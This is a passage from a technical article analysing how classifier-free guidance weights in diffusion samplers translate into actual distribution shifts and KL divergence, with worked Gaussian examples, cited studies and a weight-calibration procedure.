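This is the score of a normal distribution with variance 1/a(t). At t = 10 that variance is 9.43, whereas the tilted distribution with the same noise added has variance 10.5. The guided score's distribution is too narrow at every noise level above zero, so the score pulls samples toward the centre too strongly.

The deterministic sampler moves x by half the score, which gives dx/dt = ½·a(t)·x. Therefore the logarithm of x² changes at rate a(t), and integrating gives

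x² ∝ (1+t)³ / (2+t)²

The right-hand side is 1/4 at t = 0 and, if the starting noise T is very high, very close to T at t = T. Sampling from t = T down to t = 0 therefore divides x² by 4T. The starting samples have variance T, so the final samples have variance 1/4.

The stochastic sampler uses the full score and keeps adding noise. If V is the variance of its samples, then

dV/dt = 2·a(t)·V − 1

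The first term is the pull of the score and the second is the fresh noise. Dividing V by h(t) = (1+t)⁶/(2+t)⁴ removes the first term and leaves d(V/h)/dt = −1/h. The starting variance contributes T/h(T), about 1/T, which vanishes when the starting noise is very high. What remains is

V(0) = h(0) × ∫ (2+t)⁴/(1+t)⁶ dt, from t = 0 to infinity

Substituting u = (2+t)/(1+t) turns the integral into ∫₁² u⁴ du, which is 31/5. Since h(0) = 1/16, the variance is 0.3875.

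The KL divergence of a normal distribution with variance v from the unconditional distribution is ½·(v/2 − 1 − log(v/2)). The last column of the table gives the weight at which an exact tilt would have the same variance.

| Distribution | Variance | KL from the unconditional model (nats) | Equivalent exact weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional model, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Exact tilt, γ = 3 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 3 |
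| Stochastic sampler, γ = 3 | 0.3875 | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| Deterministic sampler, γ = 3 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 7 |

These variances match Bradley and Nakkiran's general formulas, which are 2/(γ+1) for the tilt, (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ−1) for the stochastic sampler and 2^(1−γ) for the deterministic one. All three equal 1 at γ = 1, where both samplers are correct. They also ran both samplers with exact scores over a range of weights and obtained the predicted variances. (Their text puts the stochastic variance at about twice the tilt's for large γ, but by their own formulas it is about half.)

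The gap widens quickly as the weight γ increases. For large weights, the stochastic sampler behaves like an exact tilt of about 2γ − 2, and the deterministic one like an exact tilt of 2^γ − 1. At γ = 7.5, a common default for image generators, these tilts are about 13 and 180. Real images are much more complicated than a single normally distributed number, so these figures don't apply to them. But the two samplers used the same scores and the same weight, and without guidance they would have produced the same distribution.

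An inverse temperature has the same problem when a sampler applies it by scaling the score. Suppose the base distribution has variance 1 and the temperature is 1/2, so the target is proportional to the base density squared and has variance 1/2. Doubling the score gives the stochastic sampler a variance of 1/3, by the same calculation. The deterministic sampler's variance shrinks toward zero as the starting noise increases, so its samples all approach the mean. This fits Ho and Salimans's report that scaling up the score gave blurry pictures. Guidance avoids total collapse because its two coefficients sum to 1, which leaves the score nearly unchanged at high noise.

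### Prediction and correction

Why does the stochastic sampler overshoot by about a factor of two? Bradley and Nakkiran answer this by splitting each of its steps into two parts. The first is an ordinary deterministic step for the conditional model, which uses half the conditional score. Subtracting that from the full guided score leaves

γ·s_c + (1 − γ)·s_u − ½·s_c = ½·[ (2γ − 1)·s_c + (2 − 2γ)·s_u ]

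where s_c and s_u are the conditional and unconditional scores. The bracket is again a guided score, with weight 2γ − 1 instead of γ. Together with the fresh noise it makes up a step of Langevin dynamics, a method that follows a score while adding noise and, if repeated at a fixed noise level, settles into the distribution with that score. Guidance therefore alternates between a predictor, which moves the conditional distribution to the next noise level, and a corrector, which sharpens it toward a tilt of 2γ − 1.

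At γ = 3, the corrector's weight is 5. In the example, an exact tilt of 5 has variance 0.33, but the sampler only gets down to 0.3875 because it takes only one corrector step before the noise level changes. In tests with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, taking more corrector steps at each level also seemed to strengthen the guidance. The tilt the sampler produces can therefore depend on the number of corrector steps at each level, which γ does not specify.

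The analysis doesn't extend to the deterministic sampler, which is more common. Bradley and Nakkiran also concede that the two samplers are very different in theory but seem to behave similarly in practice, and they leave the reason open. Overlap in the data may help explain the similarity. In one of their toy experiments, with three clusters of data, the samplers' outputs became more alike when the clusters overlapped more.

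### The exact formula for the deterministic sampler

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the deterministic sampler's output for any pair of conditional and unconditional distributions:

output(x) ∝ p(x|c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ) · exp( −½·γ·(γ−1) · ∫ g(t)²·|D(t)|² dt )

The two powers are the tilt, and the exponential is a correction to it. To evaluate the correction, start from a finished image x and trace its path back to the starting noise. At each noise level on the way:

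- D(t) is the conditional score minus the unconditional score at the point where the path passes. It measures how much the prompt changes the direction of travel there, and squaring it keeps only the size of the change.
- g(t)² is the rate at which the noising process adds noise, so disagreement counts for more where noise builds up quickly.
- γ(γ−1) sets the overall strength. It is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1, 6 at γ = 3, and 72 at γ = 9.

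For weights above 1, the minus sign lowers an image's probability if its path crosses regions where the two scores differ greatly. Normalisation cancels any reduction that all images share, so only differences in the reduction between images affect the distribution.

The formula gives the same variance, 0.25. The path that ends at x has x(t)² = 4x²(1+t)³/(2+t)², and the scores differ by x(t)/((1+t)(2+t)), so |D(t)|² is 4x²(1+t)/(2+t)⁴. Integrating over all noise levels gives x²/3. Multiplying by ½ × 3 × 2 gives x², so the correction is exp(−x²). The tilt with variance 0.5 is also proportional to exp(−x²), so their product is exp(−2x²), which has variance 0.25. About half of the correction comes from noise variances below 1.1, a level at which noise and data are of similar size.

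Jiang and Ma also tested the formula on ten equally spaced points around a circle. The unconditional distribution gives each point the same probability, and the prompt doubles the probability of four neighbouring points relative to the other six. Under an exact tilt, those four points would stay equally likely at every weight. In 200,000 samples from the deterministic sampler, the rarest of the four appeared 0.67 times as often as the most common at γ = 3, and 0.10 times as often at γ = 9. At γ = 9, the two outer points of the four, which sit next to disfavoured ones, had nearly disappeared. The observed frequencies differed from the formula's predictions by only one or two percentage points in total.

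When the guidance weight varies during sampling, its average does not determine the output, because the correction also depends on when the sampler applies each weight. Jiang and Ma designed a schedule that concentrates guidance at intermediate noise levels and compared it with constant guidance in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at the same average weight. At an average of 23, images had a colour saturation of 0.47 with constant guidance and 0.33 with the schedule. Real photographs also had a saturation of 0.33.

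### Where the probability goes

If two equally common classes of image never overlap, the KL of an exact tilt from the unconditional model is log 2 (0.69 nats) at every positive weight. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that the deterministic sampler behaves differently in a one-dimensional version, where the classes occupy separate intervals on either side of zero. As the weight rises, nearly all samples of the guided class move into a shrinking strip at the outer edge of its interval. The unconditional model gives this strip less and less probability as it shrinks, so the samples' KL from that model must grow without limit, although the theorem guarantees only extremely slow growth.

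This happens even though p(c|x) contains no preference among the images in the class. At higher noise levels the two classes overlap, and the guided score points away from the other class. The sampling path swings out past the edge of the data and returns as the noise falls. This makes it vulnerable to errors in the learned score, which are likely to be larger far from the training data. For any nonzero average error, Chidambaram and colleagues constructed a case where a large enough weight leaves almost all samples outside the data. They suggest choosing the largest weight at which paths do not swing out and back. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) describes a similar effect with separately trained classifiers. Their guidance bends paths away from the classifier's decision boundary, and different classifiers can produce entirely different paths.

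When the classes overlap, the exact tilt also moves away from the other class as the weight grows, but more slowly than the sampler's output does. Chidambaram and colleagues took two normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 1 and −1, and guided toward the first. For large weights γ, almost all samples land beyond √(γ − 1), while the peak of the exact tilt moves out only logarithmically. At γ = 101, the peak is at about 2.5 and √(γ − 1) is 10.

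Some of this distortion may be smaller in high dimensions. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of a two-cluster mixture by Pavasovic and colleagues. In that analysis, guidance overshoots the mean and shrinks the variance, but both distortions vanish as the number of dimensions goes to infinity. Images have very many dimensions, but it is less clear whether their classes resemble two cleanly separated clusters.

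### When the sampler undershoots

Pfrommer and colleagues question the usual toy examples, in which the unconditional distribution is more complicated than the conditional one. Because unconditional image models produce noticeably poor images, Pfrommer and colleagues represent the unconditional model by a single normal distribution. Their conditional model is a mixture of several normal distributions, which have the same shape as the unconditional distribution and lie equally far from its centre.

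In this setting they could write down the deterministic sampler's output. Multiplying the pull toward the humps by γ gives the same motion as an ordinary sampler for a stretched mixture, whose humps are γ times as far from the centre and have γ times the variance. But that ordinary sampler would need starting noise with γ times the usual variance. Real samplers start from the usual noise, which over-represents starting points near zero compared with what the stretched mixture requires. The output is therefore the stretched mixture multiplied by a factor proportional to

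exp( −((γ−1)/(2γ)) · |z|² )

where z is the starting noise that leads to x in the stretched version, measured in units of the usual noise. The stretching exaggerates the features that distinguish each hump. The factor favours images similar to the one that grows from zero noise, which reduces variety. Its coefficient never exceeds ½, and a further theorem shows that the factor is never narrower than a single original hump. The collapse toward the zero-noise image is thus bounded, however large the weight.

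In their one-dimensional example, the conditional distribution has humps at 3 and −3, each with variance 1, and the unconditional distribution has mean 0 and variance 1. At γ = 3 the exact tilt has humps at 9 and −9, still with variance 1. According to the closed form, the sampler's humps are centred at about 8 and −8, with a variance of about 1.7. The KL divergence from the unconditional model is about 32 nats for the sampler's distribution and 40 for the exact tilt. The sampler therefore falls short of the exact tilt here, whereas it overshot in Bradley and Nakkiran's example.

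Jiang and Ma's correction explains both results. In each example, the scores disagree most along paths that end far from the centre, so the correction pulls samples inward. In Bradley and Nakkiran's example, the prompt narrows the distribution, so pulling samples inward moves the output further from the base. In the two-hump example, the prompt pushes samples outward, so pulling them inward moves the output back toward the base. One therefore cannot correct a nominal weight by always adjusting it in the same direction.

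Pfrommer and colleagues looked for both effects in large image models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX-Klein-9B. Raising the weight pushed clusters of images along the predicted directions and had no net effect along random ones. For the second effect, they chose prompts whose images split almost evenly between two kinds at γ = 1, such as animals facing left or right. The share of images matching the zero-noise image grew with the weight, though some of the other kind remained even at high weights. Exactly zero noise often produced broken images, so they instead used noise with only its coarse structure removed. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume the conditional and unconditional distributions have the same covariance.

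### Guidance on tokens

Masked diffusion models generate text or other discrete data by starting with every position hidden and revealing tokens one at a time. He, Rojas and Tao (2025), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, solved the guided process for outputs of one and two tokens. With a single token, guidance samples the tilted distribution exactly, because the guided rates at which the hidden position turns into each token are proportional to the tilted probabilities. If no token can belong to two classes, the output remains the conditional distribution at every weight above that of the conditional model.

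With two tokens, guided sampling no longer produces the distribution that the weight names, for nearly the same reason that ordinary temperature fails on text. The first token to appear is drawn from a tilted version of its own probabilities. Those probabilities are averaged over the possible values of the other token, and the average doesn't account for how the tilt will change that other token.

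Suppose the unconditional model gives the pairs aa, ab, ba and bb equal probability, and the prompt changes these to 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25. At γ = 2, the exact tilt gives aa a probability of 0.667 and gives ba and bb 0.167 each. Sampling with He and colleagues' rates gives 0.622 to aa, 0.211 to ba and 0.167 to bb. The KL divergence from the unconditional model is 0.46 nats for the sampled distribution and 0.52 for the exact tilt. No weight makes the exact tilt match the sampled distribution, because every tilt gives ba and bb equal probability.

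### Correcting the samples, and the cost

Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, recover the tilt by running the ordinary guided stochastic sampler and weighting its samples. Each sample carries a log weight, which starts at zero and grows along the path at the rate

½·g(t)²·γ·(γ−1)·|D(t)|²

This is the expression in Jiang and Ma's correction with the sign reversed, so the weights restore the probability that samples lose when their paths cross regions where the two scores differ greatly. The sampler already computes both scores at every step, so calculating the weights takes almost no extra computation. With exact scores, infinitely small steps and enough samples, the weighted samples follow the tilted distribution.

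The weights can vary enormously. In the one-number example, correcting finished samples from the deterministic sampler would require weights proportional to exp(x²). Their variance is infinite, so one rare sample far from zero can outweigh all the others. Skreta and colleagues limit this problem by resampling a batch during generation, copying samples with high weights and dropping those with low ones.

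Correcting the samples by resampling works well in small systems. A model of 13 interacting particles was trained at one temperature and used to sample at 0.4 times that temperature. Scaling the score alone gave an error of 0.189 in the distribution of distances between particles, and adding resampling reduced the error to 0.048.

Resampling is less efficient for images. In Stable Diffusion XL, it filled each batch with nearly identical pictures, so Skreta and colleagues kept only one picture from each batch of 64. When they divided the log weights by a constant and resampled during only part of the process, a batch of 1,024 contained about 16 distinct pictures, but the weights no longer targeted the exact tilted distribution.

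| Method | Weight | Text match (CLIP) | Predicted human preference (ImageReward) | Object and colour test (GenEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 7.5 | 36.71 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Full correction | 5.5 | 36.72 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Weakened correction | 5.5 | 37.85 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

The comparison covers only eight prompts, and the corrected methods used about 64 times as many sampling runs per distinct picture. The improvement therefore doesn't show that sampling from the tilted distribution produces better pictures, especially since the weakened correction scored highest.

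Sampling from the exact tilt may not be desirable. Bradley and Nakkiran note that guidance can improve images either by changing the ideal distribution for the better or by bringing a flawed network's samples closer to what the ideal sampler would produce. In a toy example with one dominant cluster, a small network had learned the score accurately near that cluster and poorly elsewhere. At γ = 3, samples concentrated where the network was accurate, so its errors in the score had less effect. Some of the shift that guidance causes in a real model may therefore correct the base model's errors.

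### What the weight is worth as a tilt

A realised tilt can still be compared with the nominal one by asking which exact tilt has the same KL from the unconditional model.

| Example | Sampler | Weight set | Exact weight with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distributions with variances 2 and 1 | Stochastic | 3 | 4.2 |
| Normal distributions with variances 2 and 1 | Deterministic | 3 | 7 |
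| One unconditional hump and two conditional humps | Deterministic | 3 | 2.7 |
| Two tokens | Masked | 2 | 1.7 |
| Two equal classes that never overlap | Deterministic | Very large | None, because the exact tilt stays at 0.69 nats |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence against using λ as a unit, because they differ only in the sampler. Developers usually choose a sampler for its speed or image quality. Many reports of a guidance weight would be incomplete without the sampler, the number of corrector steps and the schedule.

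The interpretation of λ as the marginal increase in KL per nat of log p(c|x) also fails. At γ = 3, this rate should be 3. In the example with variances 2 and 1, log p(c|x) equals −x²/4 plus a constant, and the actual rate is 2/v − 1, where v is the variance of the samples. The rate is therefore about 4.2 for the stochastic sampler and 7 for the deterministic sampler.

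## How much KL does a guidance weight spend, and why does it differ between models?

For a stochastic sampler, one can calculate how much KL divergence a given guidance weight has produced. Guidance slightly shifts each of the sampler's random steps, and the calculation adds up the KL from each shift. The weight enters the total as (γ − 1)², but the rest depends on the model, the prompt and how the sampler runs, so the weight alone does not determine the KL.

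### The cost of one step

In the standard set-up, which Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, write out in full, each step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution. The network's score determines the mean of that distribution, and the sampler sets its variance in advance. Guidance moves the mean and leaves the variance alone. For two normal distributions with the same variance, the KL divergence is

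KL of one step = |shift in the mean|² / (2 × variance of the step's noise)

The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum. The KL between guided and unguided paths is therefore the sum of the step costs, averaged over the paths that the guided sampler takes. This is the path KL. With very small steps the sum becomes an integral, which Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, state for any guidance term G(t) added to the sampler's motion:

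path KL = ∫ average of |G(t)|² / ( 2·g(t)² ) dt

As before, g(t)² is the rate at which noise enters. In classifier-free guidance, the guided score differs from the conditional score by (γ − 1)·D(t), where D(t) is the conditional score minus the unconditional one. A stochastic sampler multiplies the score by g², so G is g²·(γ − 1)·D, and

path KL from the conditional model = ½·(γ − 1)² · S, where S = ∫ g(t)² · average of |D(t)|² dt

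If KL is measured from the unconditional model, the factor is γ² instead of (γ − 1)². The operator chooses γ but not S, which measures how much the two scores differ along the sampling path. Recording S during sampling takes almost no extra work.

The path KL is never smaller than the KL between finished images, because it also includes differences in the routes the two samplers take to the same image.

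### A check on the Gaussian example

The earlier example with normal distributions of variance 2 (unconditional) and 1 (conditional) allows an exact check. At noise variance t, D is −x/((1+t)(2+t)). Writing u for (2+t)/(1+t), the variance of the guided stochastic samples at γ = 3 is (1+t)²·(u − u⁻⁴)/5, and the integral simplifies to

S = (1/5) · ∫₁² ( 1/u − u⁻⁶ ) du = ( log 2 − 31/160 ) / 5 = 0.0999

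The path KL is then ½ × 4 × 0.0999 = 0.200 nats from the conditional model and ½ × 9 × 0.0999 = 0.449 nats from the unconditional one. The finished samples have variance 0.3875, so their endpoint KL is 0.168 nats from the conditional model and 0.417 nats from the unconditional one.

The path KL exceeds the endpoint KL by 0.032 nats in both cases, and this is no coincidence. Given a finished image, an unguided stochastic sampler's path back to the starting noise follows the same law as the ordinary noising process, whether or not the model had a prompt. The excess measures how far guided paths depart from that process, so it doesn't depend on the choice of base. Subtracting one path KL from the other therefore gives the difference between the endpoint KLs, which is the average of log( p(x|c)/p(x) ) over the guided images:

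average of log( p(x|c)/p(x) ) = (γ − ½) · S

Here it is 0.25 nats. If the scores are exact, the same recorded number therefore gives both an upper limit on the shift and the model's estimate of how well the images match the prompt.

The next table gives results of the same calculation at other weights, based on the variance formulas of Bradley and Nakkiran. All values are KL divergences from the conditional model, in nats.

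| γ | Path KL, stochastic sampler | Endpoint KL, stochastic sampler | Endpoint KL, deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 1.19 | 0.63 | 2.27 |

Between γ = 2 and γ = 9, (γ − 1)² grows 64-fold, but the path KL grows only about 18-fold. S shrinks as the weight rises because stronger guidance keeps the paths closer to the centre, where the two scores differ less. A developer therefore can't predict the path KL at one weight by scaling a measurement at another by (γ − 1)². The path KL also becomes a looser upper bound on the endpoint KL as the weight rises, and at γ = 9 it is nearly twice as large.

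The deterministic sampler's endpoint KL is higher than the stochastic sampler's path KL in every row. So a path KL recorded with a stochastic sampler isn't a safe upper limit on a deterministic sampler's endpoint KL at the same weight.

### Deterministic samplers

A deterministic sampler adds no noise, so the variance in the denominator is zero and the path KL is infinite. The guided and unguided samplers have no paths in common. The distributions of their finished images can still overlap, so the endpoint KL can be finite. Calculating it requires estimating how probable each finished image is under both distributions.

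Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, derived a formula that needs only the scores along the guided paths. In the notation used here, with s_u for the unconditional score,

endpoint KL from the unconditional model = −½·γ · ∫ g(t)² · average of [ div D(t) + s_u(t)·D(t) ] dt

The divergence, div D, is negative where guidance squeezes neighbouring paths together. This packs the samples more densely than the base model would, which raises the KL. The product s_u·D is positive where guidance pushes towards images that are common under the unconditional model, which lowers the KL. In the Gaussian example at γ = 3, squeezing adds 1.04 nats and the push towards the common centre subtracts 0.44. The total of 0.60 agrees with the value calculated earlier from the final variance.

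The divergence term takes the most computation because it sums one derivative for every coordinate of the image. Chen and colleagues estimate it by probing the network with random vectors, a standard shortcut. In an example with two overlapping two-dimensional normal distributions, they found that the KL rises with the guidance weight, and that guidance moves samples further from the unconditional distribution than an exact tilt does for a similar match to the condition. They also used the formula to train guidance schedules for two image generators, EDM-XXL and Stable Diffusion XL, by rewarding a match to the prompt and penalising the KL.

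Takakura and colleagues describe the endpoint KL as "not directly measurable". In one experiment they made images bluer and used ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, to judge how far the images had strayed. Because their sampler is stochastic, they could have used the path KL as an upper limit on the endpoint KL. Published curves of KL against guidance weight for large image generators are hard to find, although the tools to produce them now exist.

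### The same weight in two image generators

Takakura and colleagues' steepest guidance pushes a model towards a reward instead of a prompt. At each step it makes several quick guesses at the final image and uses them to estimate V, the average final reward expected from the current noisy image. It then moves the image in the direction that raises V fastest, with guidance term G = λ·g²·∇V. The exact tilt instead uses the gradient of the logarithm of the average of exp(λ × reward), and the logarithm biases any estimate made from a few guesses.

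They prove that for any guidance term, the gain in average reward is the integral of the average of G·∇V. Substituting their choice of G into this integral and into the path KL formula gives

gain in average reward = λ·Γ

path KL = ½·λ²·Γ

where Γ is the integral of g² times the average of |∇V|². Dividing one by the other, the path KL per unit of reward gained is λ/2. So the weight again fixes a rate, and Γ determines the amount. (The exact tilt's rate of λ applies to the next small gain in reward, whereas λ/2 is an average over the whole gain.) Γ depends on the model and the reward, and also on λ, because the average is over guided paths.

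If the starting noise carries no information about the finished image, Γ at very small λ is the variance of the reward under the base model. The path KL is then about λ²/2 times that variance, the same as for a weak tilt. At larger λ, steepest guidance and tilting produce different distributions. In a test with two humps of data and a reward of 10 for landing on the right-hand side, steepest guidance put its samples in the right-hand hump, but their distribution didn't match the tilted one.

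The experiments in the same paper allow a rough comparison between Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and FLUX.1 [dev] (2024). Takakura and colleagues tuned λ separately for each model, reward and prompt, and in three cases they chose the same λ for both models. The gains below come from their reported averages over 32 images, and each path KL is λ/2 times the gain. Blueness is each pixel's blue value minus its red and green values, averaged over the image. Compressibility is minus the size of the JPEG file, in units of 10,000.

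| Reward and prompt | λ | Gain, Stable Diffusion | Gain, FLUX | Implied path KL, Stable Diffusion (nats) | Implied path KL, FLUX (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueness, portrait of a lion | 500 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 150 | 50 |
| Blueness, mountain lake | 500 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 198 | 165 |
| Compressibility, portrait of a lion | 100 | 9.10 | 3.58 | 455 | 179 |

With the same reward, prompt and λ, the implied KL differs between the two models by factors of 3.0, 1.2 and 2.5. The absolute values aren't very reliable, because the theorem describes exact guidance in continuous time, while the experiments used four guesses per step, produced by approximate methods, and a finite number of steps. The sampling settings also differed between the models, so the gap isn't due to the networks alone.

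### Conventions and bases

Some mismatches between guidance weights arise only because papers define the weight differently. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used a weight of 5.0 with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is γ = 5 under their formula. Under Ho and Salimans's convention, a weight of 5 means γ = 6. In the Gaussian example, the stochastic sampler's path KL is 0.52 nats at γ = 5 and 0.68 nats at γ = 6.

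The choice of base matters most at low weights. The path KL from the unconditional model is γ²/(γ − 1)² times the path KL from the conditional one, a ratio of 9 at γ = 1.5, 2.25 at γ = 3 and 1.33 at γ = 7.5. Both bases are valid, but KL from the unconditional model measures the whole effect of the prompt, while KL from the conditional model measures only what guidance adds to the model's ordinary response to the prompt.

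### Schedule, noise and steps

With exact scores, very small steps and a constant weight, the noise schedule doesn't directly change the KL, because g(t)² dt is the amount of noise variance covered in a step. The integral over all noise levels is therefore the same however fast the sampler passes through them. Rescaling the image at each noise level doesn't change the KL either, because the score shrinks in proportion as the image grows.

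The schedule starts to matter once guidance applies to only some of the steps, because "the last half of the steps" can cover quite different noise levels in two samplers. In the Gaussian example at γ = 3, about 46% of the path KL comes from noise variances above 1, so a cut-off near that level removes a large part of the KL. For ImageReward, Takakura and colleagues guided FLUX from step 10 to step 50 of 50, a range covering 80% of its steps. They guided Stable Diffusion from step 120 to step 160 of 160, a range covering 25% of its steps, and applied guidance only at every fifth step within it.

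The amount of noise the sampler injects has a larger effect on path KL. Between the deterministic sampler and the standard stochastic one lies a whole family of samplers, which inject a fraction κ of the standard noise variance and follow the score (1 + κ)/2 times as strongly as the standard sampler does. Without guidance they all produce the same distribution. With guidance, the path KL for a given gap between the scores is the standard value multiplied by

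(1 + κ)² / (4κ)

This factor is 1 at the standard noise level, 3.0 at a tenth of it and 25.5 at a hundredth. Most of that increase does not reflect a change in the images. In the Gaussian example, removing the noise sends the path KL to infinity, but the endpoint KL from the unconditional model increases only slightly (0.42 to 0.60 nats). Path KLs are therefore comparable only between samplers with the same noise setting.

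Sampling in a finite number of steps adds its own error. *The Value of Covariance Matching in Gaussian DDPMs and the Lanczos Sampler* (2026) analyses classifier guidance at its ordinary strength, where the aim is to reproduce the conditional distribution. With T steps and a popular choice of step noise, the KL between the intended and actual image distributions shrinks no faster than 1/T. If the sampler learns the best covariance for each step's noise, the KL shrinks at least as fast as 1/T². Ten times as many steps would thus cut the error by a factor of about ten in the first case and a hundred in the second. Two samplers with the same nominal weight and number of steps can therefore differ solely because of how they set the step noise.

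### Prompts

In the Gaussian example, a more specific prompt leads to a larger KL at the same guidance weight. Suppose the unconditional variance is still 2, but a second prompt narrows the distribution to a variance of 0.5 instead of 1. At γ = 3, S rises from 0.100 to 0.237, and the path KL from the conditional model rises from 0.20 to 0.47 nats. If a prompt didn't change the distribution at all, the conditional and unconditional scores would be identical and the path KL would be zero at any weight.

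At γ = 1, the reference point for comparing prompts, the conditional sampler is exact and its KL from the unconditional model is ½·S. Averaged over prompts, this KL equals the mutual information between prompts and images, which is the average information, in nats, that an image provides about its prompt. With 1,000 equally common classes, it is at most 6.9 nats. Free-form text prompts have no such limit and vary far more in specificity than class labels, so an average KL over a set of prompts depends as much on the prompts as on the model.

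### Score error

The formulas so far assume exact scores, but a real network's errors also add to the KL. If an error e in D is unrelated to D, the average of |D + e|² is the average of |D|² plus the average of |e|². The error then adds ½·(γ − 1)² times the corresponding integral for e to the path KL. Guidance multiplies the error by the same factor as the intended push, and the total KL doesn't show how much comes from each.

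Training a better classifier doesn't necessarily help. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) shows that a classifier can predict labels almost perfectly and still give very inaccurate guidance. Its counterexamples add a fine ripple to the true class probabilities. Guidance depends on the slope of the log probability, which can be steep even when the ripple is small. A ripple of height 0.001 in the log probability barely changes the predictions, but if it repeats every 0.0006 units, its slope reaches about 10.

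The paper proves that if a classifier is smooth enough and the average KL between the true and predicted label probabilities is ε², the average squared error in the guidance is at most about d·ε, where d is the number of dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It also gives an example showing that this rate can't be improved in general. The bound grows with the square root of the classifier's KL, so making the KL 100 times smaller makes the bound only 10 times smaller.

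In classifier-free guidance, errors in either of the two learned scores enter D.

### Dimension

KL adds up over independent parts. Suppose an image consists of 100 independent numbers, each with unconditional variance 2 and conditional variance 1. Guidance at γ = 3 reduces the variance of each number to 0.3875, as before. |D|² is now a sum of 100 equal terms, so the path KL from the conditional model is 20 nats instead of 0.20, and the endpoint KL is 16.8 nats instead of 0.168. Best-of-n sampling would need n of about 50 million to reach an endpoint KL of 16.8 nats, whereas n = 2 already exceeds 0.168.

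This is probably a large part of why path KLs for image generators can run to tens or hundreds of nats. Dividing by the number of pixels doesn't necessarily give a fair comparison, because neighbouring pixels are mostly redundant. Doubling an image's resolution, for example, shouldn't quadruple its KL. The effective number of independent parts depends on the data and the prompt, and nobody supplies it with the model.

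### Updating the model

In 2023, Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise various rewards, using 50 sampling steps and a guidance weight of γ = 5 that seemed to stop fitting the model during training. One of their methods generated 10,000 images per round, trained on the best tenth for each prompt, and repeated. They at first trained only the conditional prediction, because the reward could depend on the prompt. Quality fell rapidly after the first round.

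They hypothesised that the cause was the guidance weight "becoming miscalibrated each time the model is updated". Worse samples from one round then became worse training data for the next. As a remedy, they trained the guided prediction itself, with the weight fixed at 5, so that training and sampling used the same combination of scores. This made no difference after one round but was essential after several. The result supports their explanation, but they didn't measure the weight's calibration directly.

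The path KL formula suggests how such a miscalibration could arise. Suppose an update changes the conditional score by δ and leaves the unconditional score alone. The guided score then changes by γ·δ. At γ = 5, the update moves the sampler five times as far at each step as it would without guidance, and the KL over the same paths is 25 times as large. If the update instead changed both scores by δ, the guided score would change by only δ. One network makes both predictions, so a real update probably falls between these cases.

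Building guidance into a network's weights can also remove the base needed to measure the KL. A developer can train a network to output the guided score directly, which avoids running the model twice at every step, but even the network's lowest setting may then include guidance. The training that Black and colleagues used fits the network to γ = 5, so its conditional prediction alone is no longer the natural starting point. In both cases, calculating how far the outputs have moved requires the earlier model.

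### What published weights show

Researchers often report the weight that worked best, and these weights seem to allow a direct comparison of models. The table gives the λ that Takakura and colleagues selected for steepest guidance for three prompts, in order: a portrait of a lion, a rainy street in Tokyo and a mountain lake. PickScore, like ImageReward, predicts human preferences.

| Reward | Range searched | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FLUX.1 [dev] |
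|---|---|---|---|
| Blueness | 50 to 500 | 500, 500, 500 | 500, 400, 500 |
| ImageReward | 20 to 70 | 50, 70, 70 | 40, 40, 50 |
| PickScore | 20 to 70 | 40, 30, 40 | 30, 20, 20 |
| Compressibility | 10 to 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 40, 40 |

The best weight for FLUX was never larger than for Stable Diffusion, and in two compressibility cases it was less than half as large. The best weight also changed with the prompt, from 50 to 70 for one reward in one model. A weight tuned on one model and prompt is therefore a poor estimate of the best weight for another.

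We can't use the table to rank the models by optimization pressure. Its entries are weights for a research method, on a different scale from γ, and the developers of the two models didn't recommend them. More than half of the 24 entries lie at the edge of the range searched, so the optimum may be well beyond it. Most of the difference between the rows reflects the units of the rewards. For the lion in Stable Diffusion, blueness has a standard deviation of 0.06 across unguided images, against 0.48 for PickScore. Multiplying each λ by its reward's standard deviation changes 500 to 30 for blueness and 40 to 19 for PickScore.

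Ordinary guidance weights are no easier to compare. The studies described so far use Stable Diffusion 1.4 at γ = 5 and Stable Diffusion XL at γ = 7.5. We can't tell from these weights which model is under more optimization pressure without S for each model and a common set of prompts.

### Calibrating a weight

A developer can replace the nominal weight with a measured one. The procedure below assumes access to both scores during sampling.

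1. Fix everything that affects the answer: the base, the sampler and its noise level, the number of steps, any guidance schedule and the set of prompts.
2. Choose a range of weights, such as 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 7.5 and 10. For every prompt, generate a batch of images at each weight.
3. Estimate the KL for each prompt and weight. With a stochastic sampler, add up the squared shift in the mean over twice the noise variance at each step, and average over the batch. With a deterministic sampler, use the formula of Chen and colleagues.
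4. Plot KL against weight for each prompt, and read off the weight that produces a chosen KL.
5. Report the typical weight together with its spread across prompts, and repeat the procedure whenever the model changes.

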